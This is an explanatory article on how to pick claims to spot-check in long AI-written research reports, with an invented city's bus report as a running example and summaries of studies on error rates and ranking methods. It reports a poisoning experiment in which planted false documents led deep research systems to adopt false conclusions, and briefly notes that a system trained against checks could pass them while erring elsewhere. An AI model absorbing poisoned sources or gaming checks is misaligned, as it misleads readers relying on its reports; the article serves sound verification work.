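# Choosing which claims to spot-check in a long AI-written report

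## What is a spot-check, and why not check every claim?

A spot-check verifies a few items out of many to judge the whole. Auditors spot-check invoices, and factory inspectors spot-check parts from a production line. Readers of AI-written reports now have reason to do the same. Given a question, a "deep research" AI system searches the web over many steps, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer one, and *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares reports from nine such systems.

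Spot-checking a long AI-written report means verifying some of its claims and using the results to decide how far to rely on the rest. A claim is a statement in the report that evidence could show to be right or wrong. The writer is the AI system that produced the report, and the checker is the person or program that compares a claim with the evidence.

### Why a report has no automatic test

A programmer can check a sorting function by writing a test that gives it a shuffled list and compares the output with the expected order. The test takes a fraction of a second, and the programmer can rerun it after every change. Tests miss plenty of bugs, but nobody has to look anything up to get a result. A report can't be run like this, so to check a sentence about the price of a bus, somebody has to find facts outside the document.

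Software can do some of the checking. The simplest programs confirm that a link opens, or that a figure in the report also appears in the source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers by nine AI research agents, found that searching for the figure was close to useless. The misattributed numbers were in the agents' own files, so almost all of them passed. A stricter program, which traced each number to the result that the paper attached it to, was rarely wrong when it passed a claim. But most of the claims it could not pass were traceable after all, so failing the check was poor evidence of error.

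### Splitting a report into claims

Before anyone can choose claims to check, the report has to become a list of claims. Take an invented report that advises an invented city, Norvale, on its bus fleet. One paragraph reads:

> Norvale should replace its 120 diesel buses with battery-electric buses by 2032. An electric bus costs about $350,000 more than a diesel one but saves about $40,000 a year in fuel and maintenance, so it pays back the difference in under nine years, and Norvale keeps its buses for twelve years. Winter range is no longer an obstacle. The neighbouring city of Eastmere has run 30 electric buses since 2021 and reports no cold-weather cancellations. The change could also transform how residents feel about public transport.

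A checker could draw these claims from it:

1. Norvale runs 120 diesel buses.
2. A battery-electric bus costs about $350,000 more than a diesel bus.
3. An electric bus saves about $40,000 a year in fuel and maintenance, compared with a diesel bus.
4. At those figures, an electric bus pays back its extra cost in under nine years.
5. Norvale keeps its buses for twelve years.
6. Eastmere has run 30 electric buses since 2021.
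7. Eastmere reports no cold-weather cancellations.

Several parts of the paragraph are missing from the list. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft tool that uses a language model to split text in this way. Claimify keeps only statements that someone could objectively verify as true or false, and its guidelines exclude opinion, speculation, advice and interpretation. "Norvale should replace its buses" is advice, and the sentence about residents' feelings is speculation. The remark that winter range is no longer an obstacle is probably an interpretation, though the recommendation depends on it. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a method for scoring the factual accuracy of long texts, uses a similar rule. It defines a verifiable claim as one that describes "a single event or state with all necessary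 modifiers", where modifiers are details such as time and place that tie the claim to something in the real world.

The modifiers matter because careless splitting can drop them and change what a claim means. If the third claim shrinks to "electric buses save $40,000 a year", a checker may find a city where electric buses save $15,000 compared with hybrids and call the report wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing for this by restoring the missing context and seeing whether the verdict changes. Splitting can just as easily drop attribution, turning "Eastmere reports no cancellations" into the stronger claim "Eastmere had no cancellations". In an example from Microsoft's *Claimify* post, a simple prompt turned a United Nations finding about contaminated water and illness in Libya into a plain assertion that the water had made people ill.

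Two sensible people can also split the same text into very different numbers of claims. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitting methods over the same 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and the totals ranged from 7,475 claims to 29,036. Some of that gap arises because some methods extract claims from opinions and introductory sentences, and some because methods split sentences too finely. Song and colleagues found that an earlier method turned one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. People also disagree about which sentences contain a factual claim. Three annotators who marked such sentences reached an agreement score of 0.44 in their first practice round and 0.72 in the final one, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

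The way a report is split into claims affects its error rate, which is the share of claims that are false or unsupported. A splitter that cuts each true sentence into five true claims lowers the error rate even though the report hasn't changed. Comparing two error rates therefore means little unless the same method produced both lists of claims.

A list of claims also leaves out the reasoning that connects them. All seven claims about Norvale could be true and the recommendation still bad, for example if Eastmere has mild winters and Norvale does not. Song and colleagues concede that some assertions lose essential context when split into short pieces, such as the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A checker who works from a list should therefore keep the original paragraph open beside it.

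### Supported by the source, or true?

Suppose the report cites a document for the $40,000 saving, and the checker finds the figure there. The citation supports the claim, but the claim could still be false, because the document might be a manufacturer's brochure or ten years old. A claim can also be true when its citation doesn't support it. For example, Norvale may keep its buses for twelve years even though the page cited for this is about something else.

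Evaluations of AI-written reports often treat whether a claim matches its cited source and whether it is true as the same question. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), the "factuality" score measures how well each claim matches its cited source. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepFact* that this kind of check skips claims without a citation, and that the cited source may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Other evaluations distinguish the questions. In *DEER* (2025), raters judge whether the source supports the claim, and a separate step assesses whether the source is trustworthy. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which covers financial research, has different rates for claims that outside evidence confirms, claims that the evaluation could not verify, and claims that are absent from their cited source.

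A claim can be false even when its cited source supports it, so a matching citation is limited protection. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated documents that argued for false conclusions in a credible style, and placed them among the material that deep research systems could retrieve. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without such a document, but 54.7% did on average when a single one was present. A checker who only compared the conclusion with the planted document would find a perfect match. The experiment doesn't estimate how often ordinary reports go wrong this way, because the researchers built the documents to mislead and made sure the systems could find them.

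Checking whether a source supports a claim usually takes less work than checking whether the claim is true, because the citation gives the checker a place to look. Checking truth means searching for evidence that the writer may never have retrieved. Wu and colleagues' procedure sensibly checks the cited pages first, then runs a limited search beyond them if needed.

A spot-check often can't establish whether a claim is true or false. When annotators working with Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with web search results, they found 55% supported and 2.8% contradicted. About 42% were inconclusive, mostly because the claim was too vague or because no result confirmed the link between its parts. The annotators worked from lists of search results, and reading the full documents would presumably have settled more claims. Still, anyone who spot-checks a report should expect "I could not confirm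 this" far more often than "this is wrong", and should record the two separately.

### What it would cost to check everything

The Norvale paragraph contains seven claims, so a report of forty such paragraphs would contain 280, which is an ordinary number. Huang and colleagues found in a pilot study that a research report can contain hundreds of verifiable statements, and that one difficult claim can take hours to check because the evidence is technical and scattered over several documents. Annotators were slower and less accurate even slightly outside their speciality, and their attention faded over long sessions.

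Huang and colleagues' finished benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims from 20 reports, or about 25 minutes a claim. Part of that time went on later rounds in which experts reviewed the verdicts of AI checkers. The first round took about two thirds of the effort, so a single pass took perhaps 17 minutes a claim. At that pace, checking the 280 claims about Norvale would take nearly 80 hours, or two working weeks. This estimate is rough and probably too high for a bus report, because the researchers deliberately chose important and error-prone claims from specialist research. Some claims about Norvale are easier to check, such as the number of diesel buses, which a phone call to the depot would settle. But even a quarter of the estimate would be 20 hours, and whoever asked for the report presumably wanted to save time. Despite all their work, the experts also misjudged many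 claims whose answers the researchers already knew.

The best argument against spot-checking is that a second AI system could check every claim, and this argument gets stronger as models improve. The checking agent that Huang and colleagues built searches the web and reads whole documents. Its standard version cost $1.16 a claim, or about $325 for the Norvale report. Its verdicts matched the benchmark 83.4% of the time, and 87.2% with a stronger model, GPT-5, which has since had several successors. At 83.4%, about 46 of the city's 280 verdicts would be wrong, and the city wouldn't know which ones. It would still have to choose which verdicts to verify, though from a better starting point than the unchecked report.

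Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, describe how generating claims scales up far more easily than verifying them. As reports grow longer, the checking budget, meaning the number of claims a checker can verify or the time they have to do it, stays roughly the same.

### Two ways to pick a claim

Suppose the city's transport officer can check ten of the 280 claims. One option is random checks, where every claim is equally likely to be picked. The officer could number the claims and let a random number generator choose. The other option is risk-weighted checks, where the officer picks claims that are likely to be wrong, would have serious consequences if wrong, or both.

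The annual saving of $40,000 is an obvious candidate for a risk-weighted check. If the true figure were $25,000, an electric bus would take fourteen years to pay back its extra cost, and Norvale keeps its buses for only twelve. The saving is a load-bearing claim, meaning that if it were false, the report's conclusion or the decision based on it would change. If Eastmere ran 28 electric buses instead of 30, the decision would stay the same. Ten random checks have less than a 4% chance of including the saving.

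People spot-check to find the errors that matter and to estimate how many errors remain. Only random checks serve the second purpose, because a random sample tends to resemble the whole report and a batch of suspicious claims does not. If three of the officer's ten riskiest claims fail, it would be a mistake to conclude that 30% of the report is wrong.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used both kinds of spot-check. An automated pipeline had accepted 14,274 claims in answers about heart disease, and experts reviewed 100 of them blind. Of the 89 claims chosen at random, 2 were wrong (2.2%). The other 11 were claims that the pipeline's judges had disputed, and 3 of those were wrong (27.3%), so checking disputed claims was a much better way to find errors. Combining the two groups would give 5 wrong in 100, but that overstates the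 error rate because disputed claims were far rarer in the full set than in the sample. Weighting each group by its share of the full set gives 3.2%, or about 452 wrong claims among those the pipeline accepted. Because the sample contained so few errors, that estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 95 to 963.

Random checks are weak at finding rare errors. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the arithmetic for audits of datasets, which also applies to claims. If each item has a 10% chance of selection, the check will miss a single bad item 90% of the time. If there are fifty bad items, the chance of missing all of them is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A random check of one claim in ten will therefore almost certainly find an error in a report that has many, provided the checker recognises an error on seeing it, but it will usually miss the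 one false number that the bus decision depends on.

### What the checker has to decide

The transport officer can check only ten claims, so checking more of the claims that the report's conclusions depend on leaves fewer places for claims picked at random. The officer then has to judge from the results how reliable the other 270 claims are. Ten passes are compatible with a fair number of errors elsewhere, and one failure could be a stray slip or a sign of many more. The AI system may also write differently because of the checks, since a developer may train it against them or someone may warn it in the prompt that the headline figures will be verified. The next report could then have correct headline figures and as many errors as before everywhere else, or the same few errors among a much larger number of easy, true statements. It is unclear whether the officer could still learn anything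 from ten checks in that case.

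## Where are the errors in AI-written reports?

The transport officer could choose ten checks better by knowing what usually goes wrong in reports like the one about Norvale's buses. Published error rates range from about 1% to more than 90%, mostly because researchers count different things as errors.

### How often claims fail

The lowest error rates come from investment memos. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems the official filings of 30 companies over 12 quarters and asked for a short memo on each company and quarter. The systems were Codex (running GPT-5.5), Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a Qwen model. A program split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims and compared each one with the same filings, labelling it "refuted" only if the filings directly contradicted it. Between 1.17%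 and 1.77% of each system's claims were refuted. Even so, 37% to 41% of each system's memos contained at least one refuted claim, because the memos averaged about 54 claims each.

Human reviewers agreed with 188 of 200 "refuted" labels, so few of those were false alarms. It is harder to tell how many errors the program missed. The researchers also audited claims it had labelled "verified", but the paper has placeholders where the results should be. The program couldn't resolve another 7% of claims, and some of those are presumably false too. The task was also easier than writing a research report, because the systems were given the right documents and didn't have to search for them.

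Failure rates are far higher when the writer has to search the web and the test is whether each cited page supports its sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Software opened every cited page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the share of citations that passed ranged from 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5). At least 94% of those models' links worked, and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. A reader who only glances at a cited page will therefore usually be reassured, even though the page may not support the sentence.

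A failed citation in this study often doesn't mean the claim is false. The judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the sentence, if the page didn't mention the fact, or if the judge was unsure. The method was probably also harsh on sentences that combine sources, because it compared the sentence with each cited page separately, and a page that supported only half of it could fail. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, which is a small number for a test of this size.

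Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, ran three leading open-source deep research systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 questions each. Sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The researchers then traced each failure back through the system's logs. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were hallucinations, meaning that the material the system was working from didn't support the statement. For MS-Agent the share was about 11%, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as citing its own internal notes instead of the documents behind them.

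If those shares hold for every failed sentence, roughly 13% of AI-Q's sentences and 8% of MS-Agent's had no proper basis. TrajectoryKit was much worse, with hallucinations making up 95% of its errors. It runs on a much smaller model, and it repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to sources that didn't contain them. GPT-5 mini, a language model, assigned all these labels and matched human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so the percentages are approximate.

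If Norvale's 280 claims had errors at the rate found in the memo study, the evidence would contradict about four of them. At the rates for AI-Q and MS-Agent, between 20 and 40 would have no proper basis in what the system read. At the rates in the citation study, somewhere between 60 and 170 would have a citation that doesn't fully support them. These estimates are rough because some studies counted claims while others counted sentences or citations, and newer models have replaced most of the ones tested.

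### Which kinds of claim fail

Invented sources used to be a bigger problem than they are now. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links produced by 2024 and 2025 systems. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that test, 13.3% of the 11,309 links from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode were invented, compared with 3.5% of 4,121 links from OpenAI's deep research.

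Those rates don't describe current systems. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool for checking links, fewer than 1% of the links in the models' final answers were confirmed dead. Onweller and colleagues found one dead link among 2,159 from GPT-5.4. The two teams tested links in different ways, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, but the drop is too large to come entirely from the difference in methods.

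Made-up references to academic papers also seem to be rare in some recent research agents. *BizSage* (2026) reports an audit of 20 outputs from a business-research system, which found no invented references among 894. Two rival systems had five and two. The system's makers ran the audit and had an obvious interest in the result. They also found that about 40% of the genuine papers one rival cited came from unrelated fields, a fault that checking only whether a paper exists would miss. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a study of 931 papers in which the DOI (the permanent code that identifies a paper) was the field most often wrong, so it is the part to look at when a reference is partly wrong.

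Misdescriptions of real sources are now the harder problem, and very recent systems still produce them. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, could tell if earlier papers had already studied a given question. In one test, the systems were given the papers and did not have to search for them. They claimed 38 times that a supplied paper closely matched the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. With so few cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from 38% to 100%. On a larger set of questions, most such errors appeared in answers that correctly called the question open, so a reader who checked only the overall conclusion would have missed them.

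Numerical errors are the best documented. Across the four systems in Luo and colleagues' study, 1,063 claims were refuted. Of these, 774 had a wrong value and 155 had miscalculated growth. In the remaining 134, the system wrongly reported that a company hadn't disclosed a figure, and Codex wrote 132 of those. In one memo on Home Depot, Codex wrote in three places that comparable sales growth was "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. Claims like this are awkward to spot-check because there is no cited figure to look up.

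An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found that wrong numbers often came from the correct document. The system had copied from the neighbouring row of a table, or had used operating cash flow in place of free cash flow. In the Norvale report, a saving of $40,000 could be a real figure from the right study that refers to fuel alone, or to a longer bus with a higher mileage. An officer who found the number on the page could easily stop checking before noticing the mismatch.

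The cardiology study described earlier found the same pattern. Of the 59 errors that experts confirmed, 42.4% were wrong numerical thresholds, such as the value at which a treatment should begin, and only 10.2% were invented attributions. Both studies may overstate the share of numerical errors, however, because a program can detect a wrong number far more easily than a misleading summary.

Lost qualifiers are common and much harder to count. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, another 23.7% of the confirmed errors concerned the strength or logic of a recommendation. Such an error might turn a treatment doctors may consider into one they should give. Luo and colleagues' program labelled 35% of all claims "partially verified", meaning the filings supported the main statement but not every value, comparison or qualifier in it. Most of these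 are probably harmless. But the program applied this label to more than twenty times as many claims as it labelled "refuted", so errors of emphasis and scope could easily outnumber flat contradictions without anyone noticing.

Reports can also leave out dates. The practitioner found memos that presented events from after the reporting period as established facts. The program tended to mark these claims "unverified" instead of "refuted" because no sentence in the filings contradicted them.

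Claims that combine several sources appear to be the riskiest. In a deep research system, one component usually extracts or summarises web pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third writes the report. Hirsch and colleagues checked each component's output against the material it had received. In TrajectoryKit, which uses the same model throughout, mistakes appeared in 14.9% of sentences in summaries of a single document, 50% in notes that drew on several documents, and 92.5% in the final report. AI-Q's extracts from single pages failed 3.8% of the time, and its summaries of several pages failed 62% of the time. The AI-Q comparison is less clean because copying a passage is easier than rewriting one, and the counts for both systems include citation mistakes. Even so, the gap is large enough to treat claims that combine sources as more likely to be wrong.

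Such claims often have no citation of their own. *DEER* uses a language model to look for earlier sentences that an uncited claim depends on, and borrows their citations. For example, a report may cite a source for the record efficiency of a solar cell, then explain in the next sentence that layered materials caused the improvement. *DEER* checks the explanation against the source cited for the record. If the report adds that the panels can withstand a hurricane, and nothing earlier supports this, *DEER* treats the claim as having no source.

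The researchers tested the procedure against claims that experts had labelled by hand. They used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 when there are neither. The software scored 79 at deciding whether a claim could be checked against an outside source, and 67.5 at identifying the exact type of claim. These scores measure how well the software sorts claims, not how often the claims are wrong. *DEER* also scores the integrity of each system's information, and the deep research systems got between 5.9 and 7.0 out of 10. That score combines factual support with the quality of the references, so a 6 doesn't mean that 40% of claims are wrong.

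The Norvale report's claim that winter range is no longer an obstacle is one of these combined, uncited claims. The payback period is also a combination, but the officer can recompute it in a minute.

Some errors are very hard to spot without expert knowledge. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had three experienced scientists examine 68 questions and answers about papers the scientists had written. From their comments, the team listed 20 error patterns in seven categories, including invented citations, invented technical terms and failures to combine several documents properly. One answer about the testing of a microphone array gave the correct number of faulty microphones but left out the main shakedown test, and so misrepresented the order of events. The scientist who knew the work noticed this, while a model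 developer who read the same answer noticed only that it lacked detail.

Ten more scientists then evaluated answers about their own papers. They readily spotted wrong and incomplete answers, and the list seemed to help them notice subtler fabrications and citation errors that they had overlooked. The study doesn't estimate how common each error pattern is, because the team chose depth over a representative sample. But it suggests that a checker should look for specific kinds of error, even in a familiar subject.

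### Do errors grow more common later in a report?

Errors may be more common towards the end of a long report. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) studied why longer answers tend to be less accurate, using models from the period of GPT-4o. It considered three explanations. An early error may lead to later ones, a model may become less reliable as the text it has already written grows, or it may state its most reliable facts first and then fill the remaining space with weaker ones. All three would make the end of a text less accurate than the beginning. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found this pattern in summaries of long documents, where unsupported statements were concentrated towards the end.

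Those studies looked at texts that a model wrote in one go, but deep research systems often work differently. MS-Agent, for example, writes one chapter at a time from separate notes, so a claim in its seventh chapter doesn't necessarily come from a longer process than a claim in its second.

In research reports, the effect of the amount of searching is better documented than the effect of a claim's position. Onweller and colleagues limited how many times a model could use its tools and measured the share of its citations that were supported. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers think models mix up facts when they handle too many sources, which fits the trouble with combined claims, but the experiment didn't test that explanation directly.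 Since the evidence on position comes from other kinds of text, a checker has only weak grounds for focusing on the last pages of a research report. A report built on a very large number of searches deserves more suspicion throughout.

### How software can rank claims by risk

Software is useful to the officer if it puts wrong claims nearer the top of the list than right ones, even if it can't settle whether a claim is true.

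The model's confidence is one possible signal of errors. A program can ask the model how sure it is, or read the probability that the model assigned to its words. But a low probability can simply mean that there were many ways to phrase the sentence, whether or not its facts are right. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on nine sets of claims, using three models and no web search. Methods based on output probabilities often did worse than methods that read the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing each word.

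Vazhentsev and colleagues train a small classifier on claims already known to be true or false. For each of the model's middle layers, the classifier estimates the probability that a claim is true, and a further step combines these estimates into one score. This method had the best average result in their comparison. Earlier classifiers of this type distinguished true statements from false ones with 60% to 80% accuracy, where guessing on an even mix would give 50%, and often did worse on subjects they hadn't been trained on.

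A reader can't inspect the internal states of a commercial model, though they could run the report's claims through an open one. The more serious limitation is that the score depends on what the model learned in training. The score may be well founded for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but the model has probably never seen the size of Norvale's bus fleet. Research reports are full of claims like the one about the bus fleet, which is why their writers need to search.

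A first pass without web search can narrow the list of claims to check. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has a language model extract the claims from a text and judge each one from memory in the same step. The model picks a label such as "supported", "likely supported" or "unsure". The program accepts the verdict only if the label is definite and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold. It checks every other claim with a web search, reading whole pages instead of the short snippets that earlier tools relied on.

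On 400 annotated answers, the final verdicts matched human verdicts 92.9% of the time when the choices were limited to supported, unsupported or irrelevant. Agreement was lowest for biographies, at 87.5%. The process used about 5,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per answer, against nearly 23,000 for VeriScore. These results cover the entire pipeline, so they don't measure how often the first pass alone accepted a false claim. The answers were short, averaging 465 words, and came from models that have since been replaced. For a long report, the first pass probably saves money on well-known facts, and the claims it sends on for searching are probably simply the less familiar ones.

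Another option is to ask the system the same question again. If it gives a saving of $40,000 in one run and $25,000 in the next, the figure needs checking. Vazhentsev and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because they require the original question and the full answer, but Norvale has both. Repetition catches few errors other than guesses. If every run finds the same manufacturer's brochure, or a planted page like those in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, every run may well repeat the same mistake.

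Disagreement between automated judges is a better-supported sign of error. In the cardiology study, as the previous section described, claims that the judges disputed were wrong far more often than claims picked at random. But of 606 cases that the software flagged, experts confirmed only 284 as hallucinations and attributed 235 to mistakes by the checking software. Flags were more reliable when more arms of the experiment raised them, marking real hallucinations 56.4% of the time when all four did and 26% when only one did.

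Finally, a system can check its own claims against the source. Earlier research that Vazhentsev and colleagues review found that models rarely correct themselves well without outside information, which a source document provides. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, the systems' own checks rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims about supplied papers, along with 3 of the 12 correct ones. Such checks are also cheap. *DEER*'s evaluation of a whole report, which includes comparing claims with their cited sources, costs about $0.50 to $1.00.

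Suppose that 28 of Norvale's 280 claims are wrong and a self-check performs as well as it did in that small test. It would flag about 23 of the wrong claims and 63 of the right ones. Just over a quarter of the flagged claims would be wrong, compared with a tenth of all claims, so checking ten flagged claims would find two or three errors, while checking ten random claims would find one. If only four claims were wrong, the self-check would flag about three of them and 69 right ones. Ten checks of the flagged claims would then miss all three errors more than 60% of the time.

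## Which claims should be checked first?

If the transport officer ranks claims only by risk of error, two equally doubtful claims rank the same, even if one is the yearly saving on an electric bus and the other is the number of buses in Eastmere. The officer also has to consider how much each error would harm the city and how long it would take to find.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the officer leaves a claim unchecked. If it has a 20% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost the city $6 million, the expected loss is $1.2 million. Checking the claim reduces that loss only if the officer notices the error. The detection rate is the probability that a checker who examines a wrong claim recognises it as wrong. At a detection rate of 60%, the check removes 60% of the expected loss, or $720,000. Dividing by the time the check takes gives a figure for comparing claims:

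value per minute = (chance the claim is wrong × loss if it is wrong × detection rate) ÷ minutes needed

Most of this formula comes from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a searcher who opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden target. Each box has a probability of containing the target, a detection rate and a search time. The searcher finds the target soonest, on average, by always opening the box with the highest value of probability times detection rate divided by search time.

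To see why, compare two boxes, A and B, that are opened one after the other. Opening A first delays a find in B by the time A takes, and opening B first delays a find in A by the time B takes. Each delay matters only if the searcher would have found the target in the box that has to wait. So A should go first if it has the higher chance of a find per minute. Lidbetter's boxes hide one target, but a report can contain several errors of very different importance, so the formula for claims also multiplies by the loss.

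Here is the calculation for six claims from the Norvale report. All the inputs are invented, but most of the losses follow from the report's arithmetic. Each electric bus costs an extra $350,000 and saves $480,000 over twelve years, at $40,000 a year. If the true saving were $25,000 a year, each bus would save $300,000, and the city would lose $50,000 a bus, or $6 million on 120 buses. These sums ignore interest and battery replacement.

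| Claim | Chance wrong | Loss if wrong | Detection rate | Minutes | Value of check | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An electric bus saves $40,000 a year | 20% | $6 million | 60% | 60 | $720,000 | $12,000 |
| Eastmere reports no cold-weather cancellations | 25% | $4 million | 50% | 20 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| An electric bus costs $350,000 more | 10% | $2.4 million | 80% | 30 | $192,000 | $6,400 |
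| Norvale keeps its buses for twelve years | 5% | $3.6 million | 90% | 5 | $162,000 | $32,400 |
| At those figures, payback takes under nine years | 1% | $6 million | 100% | 1 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Eastmere runs 30 electric buses | 10% | $20,000 | 90% | 5 | $1,800 | $360 |

If time didn't matter, the officer would check the saving first. Once checking time is counted, the saving ranks fourth, behind the payback sum, the twelve-year bus life and Eastmere's cancellations. An officer with one hour could spend all of it checking the saving and remove $720,000 of expected loss. Checking the three higher-ranked claims and the extra cost of a bus instead would take 56 minutes and remove $914,000.

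Following the ranking can leave time unused at the end of a session. With 80 minutes, an officer who worked down the list and skipped any claim that no longer fitted in the time left would never check the saving, and would finish 19 minutes early with about $916,000 removed. Checking only the saving and Eastmere's cancellations would take the full 80 minutes and remove $1.22 million. For a short list, comparing a few combinations directly is worthwhile.

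The officer can't know that the saving has a 20% chance of being wrong, but only the relative sizes of the chances affect the order. If every chance in the table were double the true figure, the order would stay the same. Time estimates can matter just as much as risk estimates. If a contact at another transport agency could confirm or correct the saving in 20 minutes, it would move up to second place.

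A quick first test, like FaStfact's first pass, also saves time. The program in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) accepts a claim if a small model is more than 99% confident that a source passage supports it, and sends the rest to a larger, more expensive model.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If the officer wrongly rejected the $40,000 saving and the city dropped the plan, Norvale would lose the $15.6 million that the buses would have saved. The formula also assumes that the claims are independent, but a report's most important claims often aren't.

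### Load-bearing claims

To find the claims the recommendation depends on, the officer can write the recommendation in one sentence, assume that one claim is false, keep everything else the same, and see whether the recommendation still holds. "Norvale should replace its diesel buses by 2032" still holds if the city has 115 diesel buses instead of 120. It probably doesn't hold if Eastmere's buses stop running in the cold.

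The false version should be realistic. "Electric buses save nothing" would overturn almost any recommendation to buy them, so the officer learns very little from testing it. For a number, the easiest method is to find the value at which the recommendation changes. Buying electric loses money if the annual saving is below about $29,200, if the city keeps its buses for less than 8.75 years, or if the extra cost is above $480,000. Those thresholds are about 27% below the report's figures for the saving and the bus life, and about 37% above its figure for the extra cost.

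Testing claims one at a time can miss two errors that overturn a recommendation only in combination. If a bus saves $32,000 a year, it still saves $384,000 over twelve years, which covers its extra cost. If the city keeps its buses for ten years, the saving at the original rate of $40,000 a year is $400,000, which also covers it. If both are true, the saving is only $320,000 and the plan loses money.

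A stricter test comes from research on school admissions, where families claim priority for reasons such as living nearby, and checking every claim is expensive. In *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice*, Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues (2026) call an unchecked claim pivotal if its truth would change the school's choice under at least one possible outcome of the other unchecked claims. In one example, three students compete for two seats. The first student is at the top of the default order and claims some priority, the second claims none, and the third claims a higher priority than the first. The first student gets a seat even if her claim is false, so it doesn't need checking. The third student's claim is pivotal because it decides who gets the other seat.

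Checking one claim can make another no longer pivotal, so in their procedure the school checks one pivotal claim and then recalculates the list. The officer can do the same. Once a phone call to the depot confirms that Norvale keeps its buses for twelve years, a true saving of $32,000 would no longer change the report's conclusion, and the officer only has to establish that the saving is above about $29,200. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated schools, this approach took about 76% fewer checks than verifying every claim and, by design, produced the same admissions. They assumed that every check gives the right answer and that every claim is simply valid or invalid, which would be less true of a report.

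The same research points to a risk in checking only the claims near a report's conclusion. A school that verified only the students it was about to admit could miss a false claim by a student it didn't admit. That claim might already have displaced another student. The same problem can arise when a report rejects an option. Suppose an early chapter of the Norvale report dismisses hybrid buses because they save only $8,000 a year. The final recommendation may never mention hybrids, but it depends on that figure.

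Whether a claim is pivotal depends only on what is possible, so a claim that is almost certainly true can still be pivotal. The officer needs the other terms of the formula to decide whether to spend an hour checking it.

Checking the claims that most affect a report's conclusion may not change a reader's judgment of the report. Wu and colleagues' evaluator, which compares pairs of reports, requests an outside check only if the answer could alter its assessment. Its choice of the better report matched people's in 69 of 80 pairs, whether or not the scoring included the results of the checks, though individual scores did change. This is weak evidence that the checks were useless, because people can easily prefer a report that contains a serious error.

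### Surprising claims

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a reason to check surprising claims early, meaning those that seemed unlikely before the officer read them. The officer starts with the odds that the claim is true, which are low for a surprising claim, and multiplies them by how many times more often the writer would assert the claim if it were true than if it were false. If the writer would assert it 60% of the time when true and 3% of the time when false, the odds are multiplied by 20.

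A claim that seemed as likely to be true as false starts at odds of 1 to 1, which become 20 to 1, or about 95%. A claim that seemed only 5% likely starts at odds of 1 to 19, which become 20 to 19, or about 51%. Although the writer is equally reliable in both cases, the surprising claim is about ten times as likely to be wrong. If the Norvale report claimed that Eastmere's electric buses travel further in winter than in summer, the officer should suspect that someone swapped two columns.

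The best objection is that AI errors often sound plausible. A language model tends to write what fits the context, so it probably asserts plausible falsehoods much more often than absurd ones. In that case the multiplier isn't 20 for every claim. If it is 4 for the plausible claim and 100 for the surprising one, the plausible claim has an 80% chance of being true and the surprising one has 84%, so the plausible claim is slightly riskier. These multipliers are invented, and with these starting odds the plausible claim is riskier only if the surprising claim's multiplier is more than 19 times as large.

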